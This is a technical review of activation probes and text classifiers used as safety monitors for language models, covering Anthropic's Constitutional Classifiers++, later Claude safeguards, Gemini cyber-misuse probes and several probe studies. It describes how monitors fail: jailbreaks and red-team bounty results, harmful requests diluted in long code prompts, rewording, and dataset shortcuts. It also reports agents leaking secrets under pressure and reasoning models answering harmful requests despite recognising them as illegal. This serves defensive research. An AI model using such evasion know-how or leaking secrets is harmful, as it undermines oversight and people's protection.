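On Qwen3-32B, the probe beat Jev by 0.20. Training accounts for about 0.17 of that lead and activations for at most 0.03. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe beat Jev by 0.51 but beat the better text classifier by only about 0.05. In a later set of Qwen episodes, the probe scored 0.98 and the text classifier 0.96, a difference within the noise. Raghav did not run the text classifier on the later gpt-oss-20b episodes, where the probe fell to 0.82.

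The two TF-IDF rows show how easily a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of activations. On Qwen3-32B, activations would have appeared to lead by 0.25 if TF-IDF had been tried only on the whole input. Most of that input is a template that repeats from call to call, which probably obscured the useful words. For the main comparison, Raghav used the better TF-IDF version for each model.

Jev's AUROC on gpt-oss-20b was 0.40 with calls grouped by scenario and round, which is worse than guessing, but 0.86 without the grouping. It had apparently learned to recognise pressure, which predicts leaks in general. Among calls under the same pressure, it tended to rank leaks below non-leaks.

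AUROC also understates the probe's advantage. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes. On the later Qwen episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the target never gave in. Jev caught 10 of 38 at a slightly lower flag rate. The text classifier caught fewer leaks than the probe at the same flag rate, even though their AUROCs were almost equal.

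The probe appears to detect mostly that a disclosure is coming, and only weakly whether the disclosure breaks a rule. The target often leaks the secret immediately after rereading the file, and a rule that checks only whether the latest input was that file scores 0.83 on Qwen3-32B and 0.80 on gpt-oss-20b. Raghav then ran new Qwen episodes in which the operator allowed sharing. When the target shared the secret straight after reading the file, the probe flagged at least 97% of the permitted disclosures and 98% of the forbidden ones. When the disclosure did not come straight after a read and the peer asked at once, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones.

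The probe's warning also comes late. On Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.75 one call before the leak and 0.53 for predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak. At the threshold that caught 31 leaks, it raised at least one false alarm in 59% of the episodes without a leak. That rate is tolerable if an alarm sends one call for review, but not if it shuts the agent down.

All six scenarios share a template, which favours a classifier that counts words. Raghav leaves open whether such a classifier would match the probes in more varied settings.

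### Probes and word counts on unfamiliar data

On familiar prompts, the probes built by Wang and colleagues did only slightly better than naive Bayes. To test probes on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers trained them on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTails or Forbidden Questions, and used three other collections for the test. AdvBench, like HarmBench, contains harmful requests, while Dolly contains harmless ones. These are the results for two sizes of Llama 3.1:

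| Model | Harmful training prompts | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | BeaverTails | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| 8B | Forbidden Questions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| 70B | BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| 70B | Forbidden Questions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The probe in the last row flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. One likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were questions, while Alpaca, like HarmBench and AdvBench, consists largely of instructions. A probe could separate the training data by distinguishing questions from instructions, and would then fail to flag nearly every harmful instruction. The larger model did worse in every harmful test.

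Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't help much either. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost most of their accuracy on AdvBench. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network were still only about 23% to 30% accurate on the prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the harm. In a plot of the activations, these prompts fell in the same clusters as the harmful originals.

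When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models classified between 96.5% and 99.5% of HarmBench prompts correctly and almost never flagged a harmless prompt from Dolly or Alpaca. This shows that they can classify harmful prompts, but a direct question makes a model compute an answer, and its activations may not represent that answer as clearly when it is only preparing to reply. The result therefore doesn't show that a better probe would find the answer at the last token of an ordinary prompt.

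Wang and colleagues did not test naive Bayes on the unfamiliar collections, so it might have failed there too. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for a related task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained detectors to flag conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used about 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the detectors on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

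The researchers used the same examples to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, a TF-IDF classifier, and language models fine-tuned to classify text. The best probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 and far outperformed TF-IDF. Probes on activations can therefore generalize to new data much better than classifiers based on word counts.

The preparation of the training data contributed to this result. McKenzie and colleagues had used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples that could be classified from a few words. This removed the cues that TF-IDF relies on and made the probe more likely to learn other features. Wang and colleagues' probes were not trained on data filtered this way.

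The fine-tuned language models were much stronger baselines. The probes did better than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B but worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. However, a probe takes far less compute to run than any of these models.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test domains noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. That comparison again mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the training data, because the prompted model received none of the new examples.

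### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

Activations have a more obvious advantage over text for predicting whether a particular model will comply than for detecting high stakes or harmful requests, because compliance depends partly on the model and not just on the text. Two models could continue the same written reasoning differently, and someone who reads only the reasoning doesn't know which model wrote it.

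In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this on open models that write out their reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning on maths and science had weakened these models' refusals. Given a harmful request, they often wrote in their reasoning that it was illegal, then answered it anyway.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model a harmful request and store its reasoning.
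2. Cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and have the model answer from that point.
3. Use a separate model to label each answer safe or unsafe.
4. Train a probe to predict the label from the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence, reduced to 50 numbers.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text model, on the same data. They also applied existing harmfulness classifiers to the reasoning in three ways. The table gives F1 and then PR-AUC on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it covers all thresholds, while F1 depends on one. Both metrics treat safe answers as the positive class.

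| Reasoning model | Probe | ModernBERT, same data | Best harmfulness result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-7B | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.59 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.61 |

The probe beat ModernBERT in every comparison, which is better evidence that activations are useful than a win over an untrained monitor. It also had the best F1 in a smaller test with 100 training examples, which GPT-4.1 received in its prompt. Graduate students who studied those examples scored 0.52, and those who hadn't seen them scored 0.57. Several said they could find no pattern in the reasoning.

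The probe had a higher F1 than the harmfulness classifiers on R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, but the classifiers matched its PR-AUC on R1-Qwen-7B and beat it on R1-Llama-8B. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a threshold better suited to the task, since the classifiers had learned to judge finished answers rather than predict them.

ModernBERT may also have been a weak baseline. Its F1 on R1-Qwen-7B varied by 0.13 between runs and averaged 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for random guesses, so it had hardly learned the task. Its scores for R1-Llama-8B are identical to those for s1.1-7B, including the error margins, which looks like a copying mistake. Chan and colleagues also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it. The size of the gain from activations remains uncertain because the comparison lacks a strong text model trained on the same labels,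 or even a word-count classifier.

The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. On s1.1-7B, its F1 rose steadily from about 0.5 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.8 at the end, so a good part of the signal came from the prompt alone. Similarly, Raghav found that much of the signal predicting a leak came with the latest message, which is also available to a text classifier.

### When training and test prompts share a source

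If the training and test prompts come from the same collection, a probe and a trained text classifier can both score well by recognising the collection, so comparing them does not rule this out.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) stacked the activations of many prompts into one large array for each layer, reduced each prompt to 20 numbers and trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks. They then used the classifier to decide which layers a Llama 3.1 8B model without its safety training should skip. Skipping those layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled output as a block, and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact.

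The 100 test jailbreaks came from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The training set was a different dataset, but its jailbreaks came from the same collection. Kadali and Papalexakis chose the test set partly to keep the two consistent. Many of the prompts assign the model a persona or order it never to refuse, so the classifier could do well by recognising that style of prompt. The study included no algorithmically optimised attacks and no text baseline.

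Style could also explain why the researchers could easily separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in early layers, and in base models that had never had safety training. Long role-play scripts would stand out early in any model. The researchers took the result as a sign that models encode adversarial intent early.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a score can be inflated when training and test prompts come from the same collections. He assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests, planted instructions and harmless text, and trained linear probes on four models. In the usual test, every collection contributed to both training and test data. In the stricter test, he left one collection out of training and tested on it, repeating this for each collection.

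| Model | AUROC, shared collections | AUROC, unseen collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes looked almost perfect on the usual test, with no sign that the Qwen probes would do much worse than the others. The differences were even larger on some individual collections than on average. When one collection of planted instructions was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 99% of it and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

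A second classifier, using the same Llama activations, identified which collection a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. The problem did not depend on this, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points among most of the collections that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identified a collection, and none closed the gap.

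An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than Wang and colleagues' results on new data would suggest. Fomin's probes learned from 16 collections at a time rather than two, which leaves fewer shortcuts that work on all of them. The variety did not help everywhere, since the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

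The text classifier needs the same training examples as the probe and a similar amount of tuning. Fomin's comparison with guard models does not match them in this way, and each detector did better on prompts closer to its training data. The probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 29%, while they flagged 3.7% and 3.0% of harmless prompts, respectively. On plainly harmful requests, which Llama Guard was trained to detect, the probe caught 65% and Llama Guard caught 97%.

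A prompted model is no substitute for a trained text baseline, because its score depends heavily on the prompt. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the same instructions for spotting commands planted in documents. Depending on the version, the model caught 11% to 93% of the commands, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A word-count classifier is a useful minimum baseline, but McKenzie and colleagues' results show that a fine-tuned language model is a much stronger one.

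The test needs hard negatives, such as the harmless inputs that Wang and colleagues made by using GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful ones. Raghav compares calls within the same scenario and round, which serves the same purpose because the harmless calls come from agents under the same pressure as those that leak.

A test of whether a detector works on unseen attack families should leave out whole collections of prompts and whole types of attack. Leaving out individual prompts is not enough, and a dataset with a new name may still contain the old prompts, as in Kadali and Papalexakis's study. Raghav's later episodes were new but reused the development scenarios, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of pressure.

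A probe and a text baseline should be compared at the same false positive rate, measured on the same harmless traffic. At its default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly's prompts but 17.4% of ordinary business emails from Enron, when it had not trained on the collection being tested.

McKenzie and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions, but they studied high-stakes conversations rather than jailbreaks. They found that averaging the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned language model often worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker one. So a probe that only matches a text classifier can still be worth adding if the two make different mistakes.

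## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system, described in January 2026, uses two classifiers to protect Claude. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a fine-tuned language model that classifies text helps judge the suspicious ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who published the design at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, developed it in stages. They also had human red-teamers test the earlier, text-only versions.

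### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are text classifiers based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different questions.

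In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that exploited the system's use of separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Attacks like these also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks could do less damage to the model's answers.

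An exchange classifier closes this gap. It first judges the prompt alone, then keeps judging the exchange as the reply grows, one batch of tokens at a time. It can reuse its computations on the prompt instead of processing the prompt again for each batch. The researchers built it without special training by running their existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges.

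In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures per query as the earlier pair of classifiers. Some of that gain may come from using a larger model rather than from seeing the prompt, since the old reply classifier was smaller than the Haiku model that replaced it. The larger model made the system 50% more expensive to run.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

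To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small internal model checks every exchange and sends the ones it flags to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can have a fairly high false-alarm rate as long as it misses few attacks. The researchers set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and at that threshold it sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage.

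The small model uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large model uses 1 unit per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units, and the second adds an average of 0.10 because it runs on one exchange in ten. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although the newer second-stage model alone had already reduced compute by a factor of 3.

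Most of the remaining cost was therefore in the screening of harmless traffic. A probe can do this screening for almost nothing.

### How the probe scores a reply

At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the joined activations of all layers, $\psi_t$:

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$$

This number is a logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, $\psi_t$ would have 36 × 2,880 = 103,680 entries, and the probe would need a weight for each. Since activations in the reply can also reflect the prompt, the probe is in effect an exchange classifier too.

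A single token can get a high score by accident, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless reply. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging the logits over 16 tokens makes the probe respond more to steady evidence than to a spike. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05, though the last token alone would give almost 1. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 1 give 0.73. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number per conversation.

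### Why a harmless opening can get a harmless score

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. When a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same text, the activations for that text are identical because they don't depend on later tokens, yet one copy is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". An ordinary loss is then lowest when the probe assigns a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

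Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens unequally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The temperature $\tau$ sets how unequal the weights are, and the researchers used $\tau = 1$. Tokens with high scores, which the probe rates as harmful, get nearly all the weight.

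For example, suppose two exchanges each have only two positions, a shared opening and a different ending. The probe scores the harmful ending at 3 and the harmless ending at −4. The table gives the total loss for the two exchanges at two possible scores for the opening.

| Score for the shared opening | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 (confidently harmless) | 2.05 | 0.07 |
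| 0 (undecided) | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Switching from equal weights to softmax weights changes which probe has the lower loss, from the undecided one to the one that scores the opening as harmless. In the harmful exchange, a score of −4 for the opening is wrong according to the label, but it adds almost nothing to the loss because the ending carries 99.9% of the weight.

The same weights also penalize false alarms. If any position in a harmless exchange gets a score of 3, that position dominates the exchange's loss. This suits a monitor that checks replies as they appear, because one alarm blocks everything after it. McKenzie and colleagues also used softmax weights in some of their probes, but to combine the token scores into one prediction for a finished conversation.

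Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The combination also worked better than a loss based on the highest score so far, which trains the probe on only one token at a time.

### The probe against text classifiers with the same training data

The researchers then compared the probe with both text classifiers from the cascade. This is a much fairer test than most comparisons of activation detectors with guard models:

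- All three learned from the same set of exchanges, though the probe needed only about a quarter of them.
- Each had a threshold that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.
- The test attacks were about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work had never gone into training a classifier.

The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. It let through fewer attacks than the extra-small text classifier and almost as few as the one built on Haiku 4.5. When it used all layers, its attack success rate was about 1.4%, and it did worse with fewer layers. Recall can't be calculated from this rate alone, because some attacks would have failed without any monitor.

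The probe did slightly worse than the better of two text classifiers with matched training, but it used a tiny fraction of the compute. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because it could use features computed by Sonnet 4, which is a larger model than Haiku 4.5. A text classifier as large as Sonnet 4 might have done better than all three. The researchers had built one and used its judgements as training labels for the probe, though labels from their ordinary data pipeline worked about as well.

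The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but give no figure. The difference matters because they set the thresholds on WildChat, where most conversations have little to do with chemistry or biology. If they had matched the thresholds on harmless science questions instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have missed more attacks.

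### Different mistakes

The probe's scores were more useful in combination with a text classifier. The researchers averaged the logits of two detectors at a time:

$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. The two text classifiers together improved only modestly on the better one alone, even though they take more compute to run than the probe and Haiku classifier.

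The likely reason is that the probe errs on different exchanges. To check this, the researchers calculated a Spearman rank correlation for each pair of detectors, which measures how similarly the two rank the same inputs. On the red-team exchanges, the correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers, as one would expect if activations contain signals the text classifiers miss. But the two text classifiers came from the same pipeline, so they may be unusually alike. A text classifier with a different design might have worked as well in combination as the probe did.

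For each pair, the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself, so the reported rates slightly underestimate the success rate of new attacks. The bias is probably small, because $\alpha$ is a single number chosen on thousands of exchanges, and equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Since $\alpha$ was chosen the same way for every pair, the bias is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between the pairs.

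### The final rule

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reply appears. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, which alone would mean a probability of 0.88. If the text classifier gives it a logit of −4, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the probability falls to 0.33. If the classifier gives it 0, the final logit is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. A strongly negative classifier logit can therefore reverse the probe's result, but a logit near 0 lowers the probability much less. In an ordinary cascade, the second stage alone would determine the result. Kramár and colleagues studied a cascade for Gemini that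 also starts with a probe but uses a prompted language model as the second stage.

The rule affects only exchanges that the probe escalates. The first threshold has to be low because the system can't catch an attack that never raises the probe's score, however good the text classifier is.

### Cost and refusals

Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic but normally does not act on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the final rule marked 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would have refused all 5.5%.

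The 0.05% includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained, so the trial can't be used to estimate recall.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They record a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack strategy gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
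| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation (separate classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The text cascade used about 43% as much compute per exchange as running the large classifier on every exchange. Replacing the first stage with a probe that needs almost no compute, and sending only 5.5% of exchanges to the second, reduces this to about 5.5%. That is one eighth as much as the text cascade used, which matches the ratio in the table. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% it reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

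On the red-team data, a cascade of this kind did better than the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. Since the text classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, the probe must have escalated only about 1% of exchanges in that test. The system that Anthropic deployed uses more compute because it escalates more exchanges, so the probe is less likely to dismiss an attack before the text classifier sees it.

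Refusals fell by about 32% in a like-for-like comparison, less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The 87% figure compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the system Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers' own version of that earlier design, shown in the table, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The single exchange classifier and the text cascade, neither of which used a probe, had even lower refusal rates than the final system. The probe may be partly responsible for the final system's higher rate, given its record on harmless science questions, but thresholds and traffic also changed between systems.

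### Strength of the red-team evidence

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Anthropic offered participants up to $35,000, with larger rewards for strategies that worked on more questions. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model listed the important points in an unprotected model's answer. An attack passed if the answer it produced covered at least half as many of those points as the unprotected model's answer did.

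The final system has the lowest rate in the table, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of finding one or none is

$$P(N \le 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield $\lambda = 1.7$ vulnerabilities on average. There would be one or none about 48% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. At the previous generation's rate, $\lambda$ would be 3.7, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement over that generation. A 95% confidence interval for the final system's true rate extends to 0.028 per thousand queries, which is worse than the previous generation's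 0.019.

The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that judge the prompt and reply together had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that does not. If all four had the same underlying rate, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the three would occur a little less than 5% of the time. The most defensible reading is that joint judgement probably made the system more robust, and that the probe then cut compute eightfold without any visible loss of robustness.

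Red-teaming is less regular than even these calculations assume. Participants made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about one every half minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on the one before. The systems also protected different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions and their marking schemes, and changed the rewards. The extra help should have made attacks easier, which would make the later systems look worse than they are, but the new questions may have been harder.

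The 30 hours are also weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system had such a long minimum time to a high-risk vulnerability. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

The text cascade's history is the best reason for caution about the final system. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 queries against the cascade without finding a strategy that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system withstood the same kind of bounty, but with about a third as many queries, so experts like these might still break it.

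During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could have the same effect as a jailbreak, regardless of how well the classifiers worked. They recommend testing the complete system from end to end, since scoring the classifiers on stored exchanges would not reveal these bugs.

### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic has since used the design against a different kind of misuse. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the version released in November.

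Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity safeguard in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on the results from both. The training data emphasises long tasks in which Claude uses software tools, because these could enable large-scale attacks. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. False alarms therefore disrupt users less than in the earlier system, so Anthropic can use a lower threshold for flagging requests.

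Several groups tested these safeguards before release. Some did most or all of their testing on Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, including a new probe trained on its activations.

| Testers | Effort | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bounty (Opus 4.8) | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak, two that worked on one simple task each |
| Private bounty (Fable 5) | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
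| UK AI Security Institute (Fable 5) | a few hours, then about two more days | answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of them |
| Trajectory Labs (mostly Opus 4.8) | five days to adapt an earlier attack | one demanding task and several simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs (mostly Opus 4.8) | about 20 hours | no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker (Fable 5) | up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

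The public bounty again found very little, and a small expert team again got further in much less time. But the two groups had different tasks and tools. Bounty participants had no direct programmatic access to the model, so they couldn't heavily automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The Institute described its results as interim and warned against treating the hours it spent as a measure of robustness.

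A more serious failure followed the release. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that both models had returned after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. A new classifier in Fable 5 blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". Because this rate covers only one known attack, it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

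False alarms have also been a problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users' everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork had triggered these switches. The January probe also raised false alarms on harmless science questions, although the announcement does not report how many switches began with a probe.

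Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity, but now describes the probe as escalating anything related to the subject. This is easier than recognising misuse, which is left to the second stage. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepts some of these blocks as a safety margin because the model is better at attacks than its predecessors.

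In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and did not obtain a working attack from it alone. In four sessions, the testers obtained one after a second, less capable model supplied critical parts. A probe on Fable 5.1 has no access to another model's activations, so it can evaluate only Fable 5.1's contribution.

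The published tests of the newer models measure the combined effect of the probe, the text classifier and Claude's own refusals. None of them measures how many more attacks get through without the probe. The comparison on 7,000 exchanges from January remains Anthropic's best evidence for the probe's own contribution, but it concerns an older model and a different subject.

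## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Anthropic tested its January probe on questions about weapons, which few users have reason to ask. The same month, Google DeepMind published a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in this area, because a security engineer checking a company's server and a criminal preparing to break into it may ask a model almost the same thing, and both can sound like ordinary programmers.

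Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model smaller than Pro and larger than Flash-Lite. The probes check what users send, which may be one prompt or a whole conversation, but not Gemini's reply. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in the public versions of Gemini. Much of the study is about how the probes perform when real inputs differ from the training data, and their worst failures were on long prompts.

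### Nine kinds of input

The researchers trained the probes on only 3,175 examples. Of these, 41 were attacks spread over several conversation turns, and none were long prompts. The researchers then measured the probes' errors on nine test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Similar examples in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short ordinary prompts | coding requests from users of a Google product | yes |
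| Long ordinary prompts | a coding request with whole code repositories attached | no |
| Short hard negatives | harmless security work, such as reviewing code for flaws | yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | conversations about security that never become malicious | yes |
| Short attacks | plain requests for help with an attack | yes |
| Long attacks | a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of code | no |
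| Multi-turn attacks | conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | short attacks altered by publicly known methods | no |
| Reworded requests | short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote in a less obvious form | no |

The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. Security experts chose and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives.

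Rewording a harmful request can make it harmless, and a detector should then let it through. The researchers therefore counted a reworded request as a successful attack only if Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An automatic judge compared the two responses.

Even the familiar kinds of input differed somewhat from the training data, since the ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The researchers also set the probes' thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested them on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. Code looks more like a cyberattack than other ordinary text does, so the probes should raise more false alarms in testing than they did on the threshold data.

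### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The simplest probe in the study scores every token with a weighted sum and averages the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 6, every harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above 0. If the prompt contains the request and 20 harmless tokens, the average is (120 − 40)/40 = 2, and the probe flags it. If the prompt contains the same request and 899,980 tokens of harmless code, the average is −1.9998, and the probe doesn't flag it.

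Lowering the threshold would not help. A prompt with no harmful tokens averages −2, so the threshold would have to fall within a gap of 0.0002, and the averages of two harmless programs would differ by far more than that.

### Attention, MultiMax and rolling windows

The study's other main designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector $y_j$. They differ in how they combine the tokens. Most use ten or twenty "heads", each with its own weights, and add up the heads' scores. The formulas below are for a single head.

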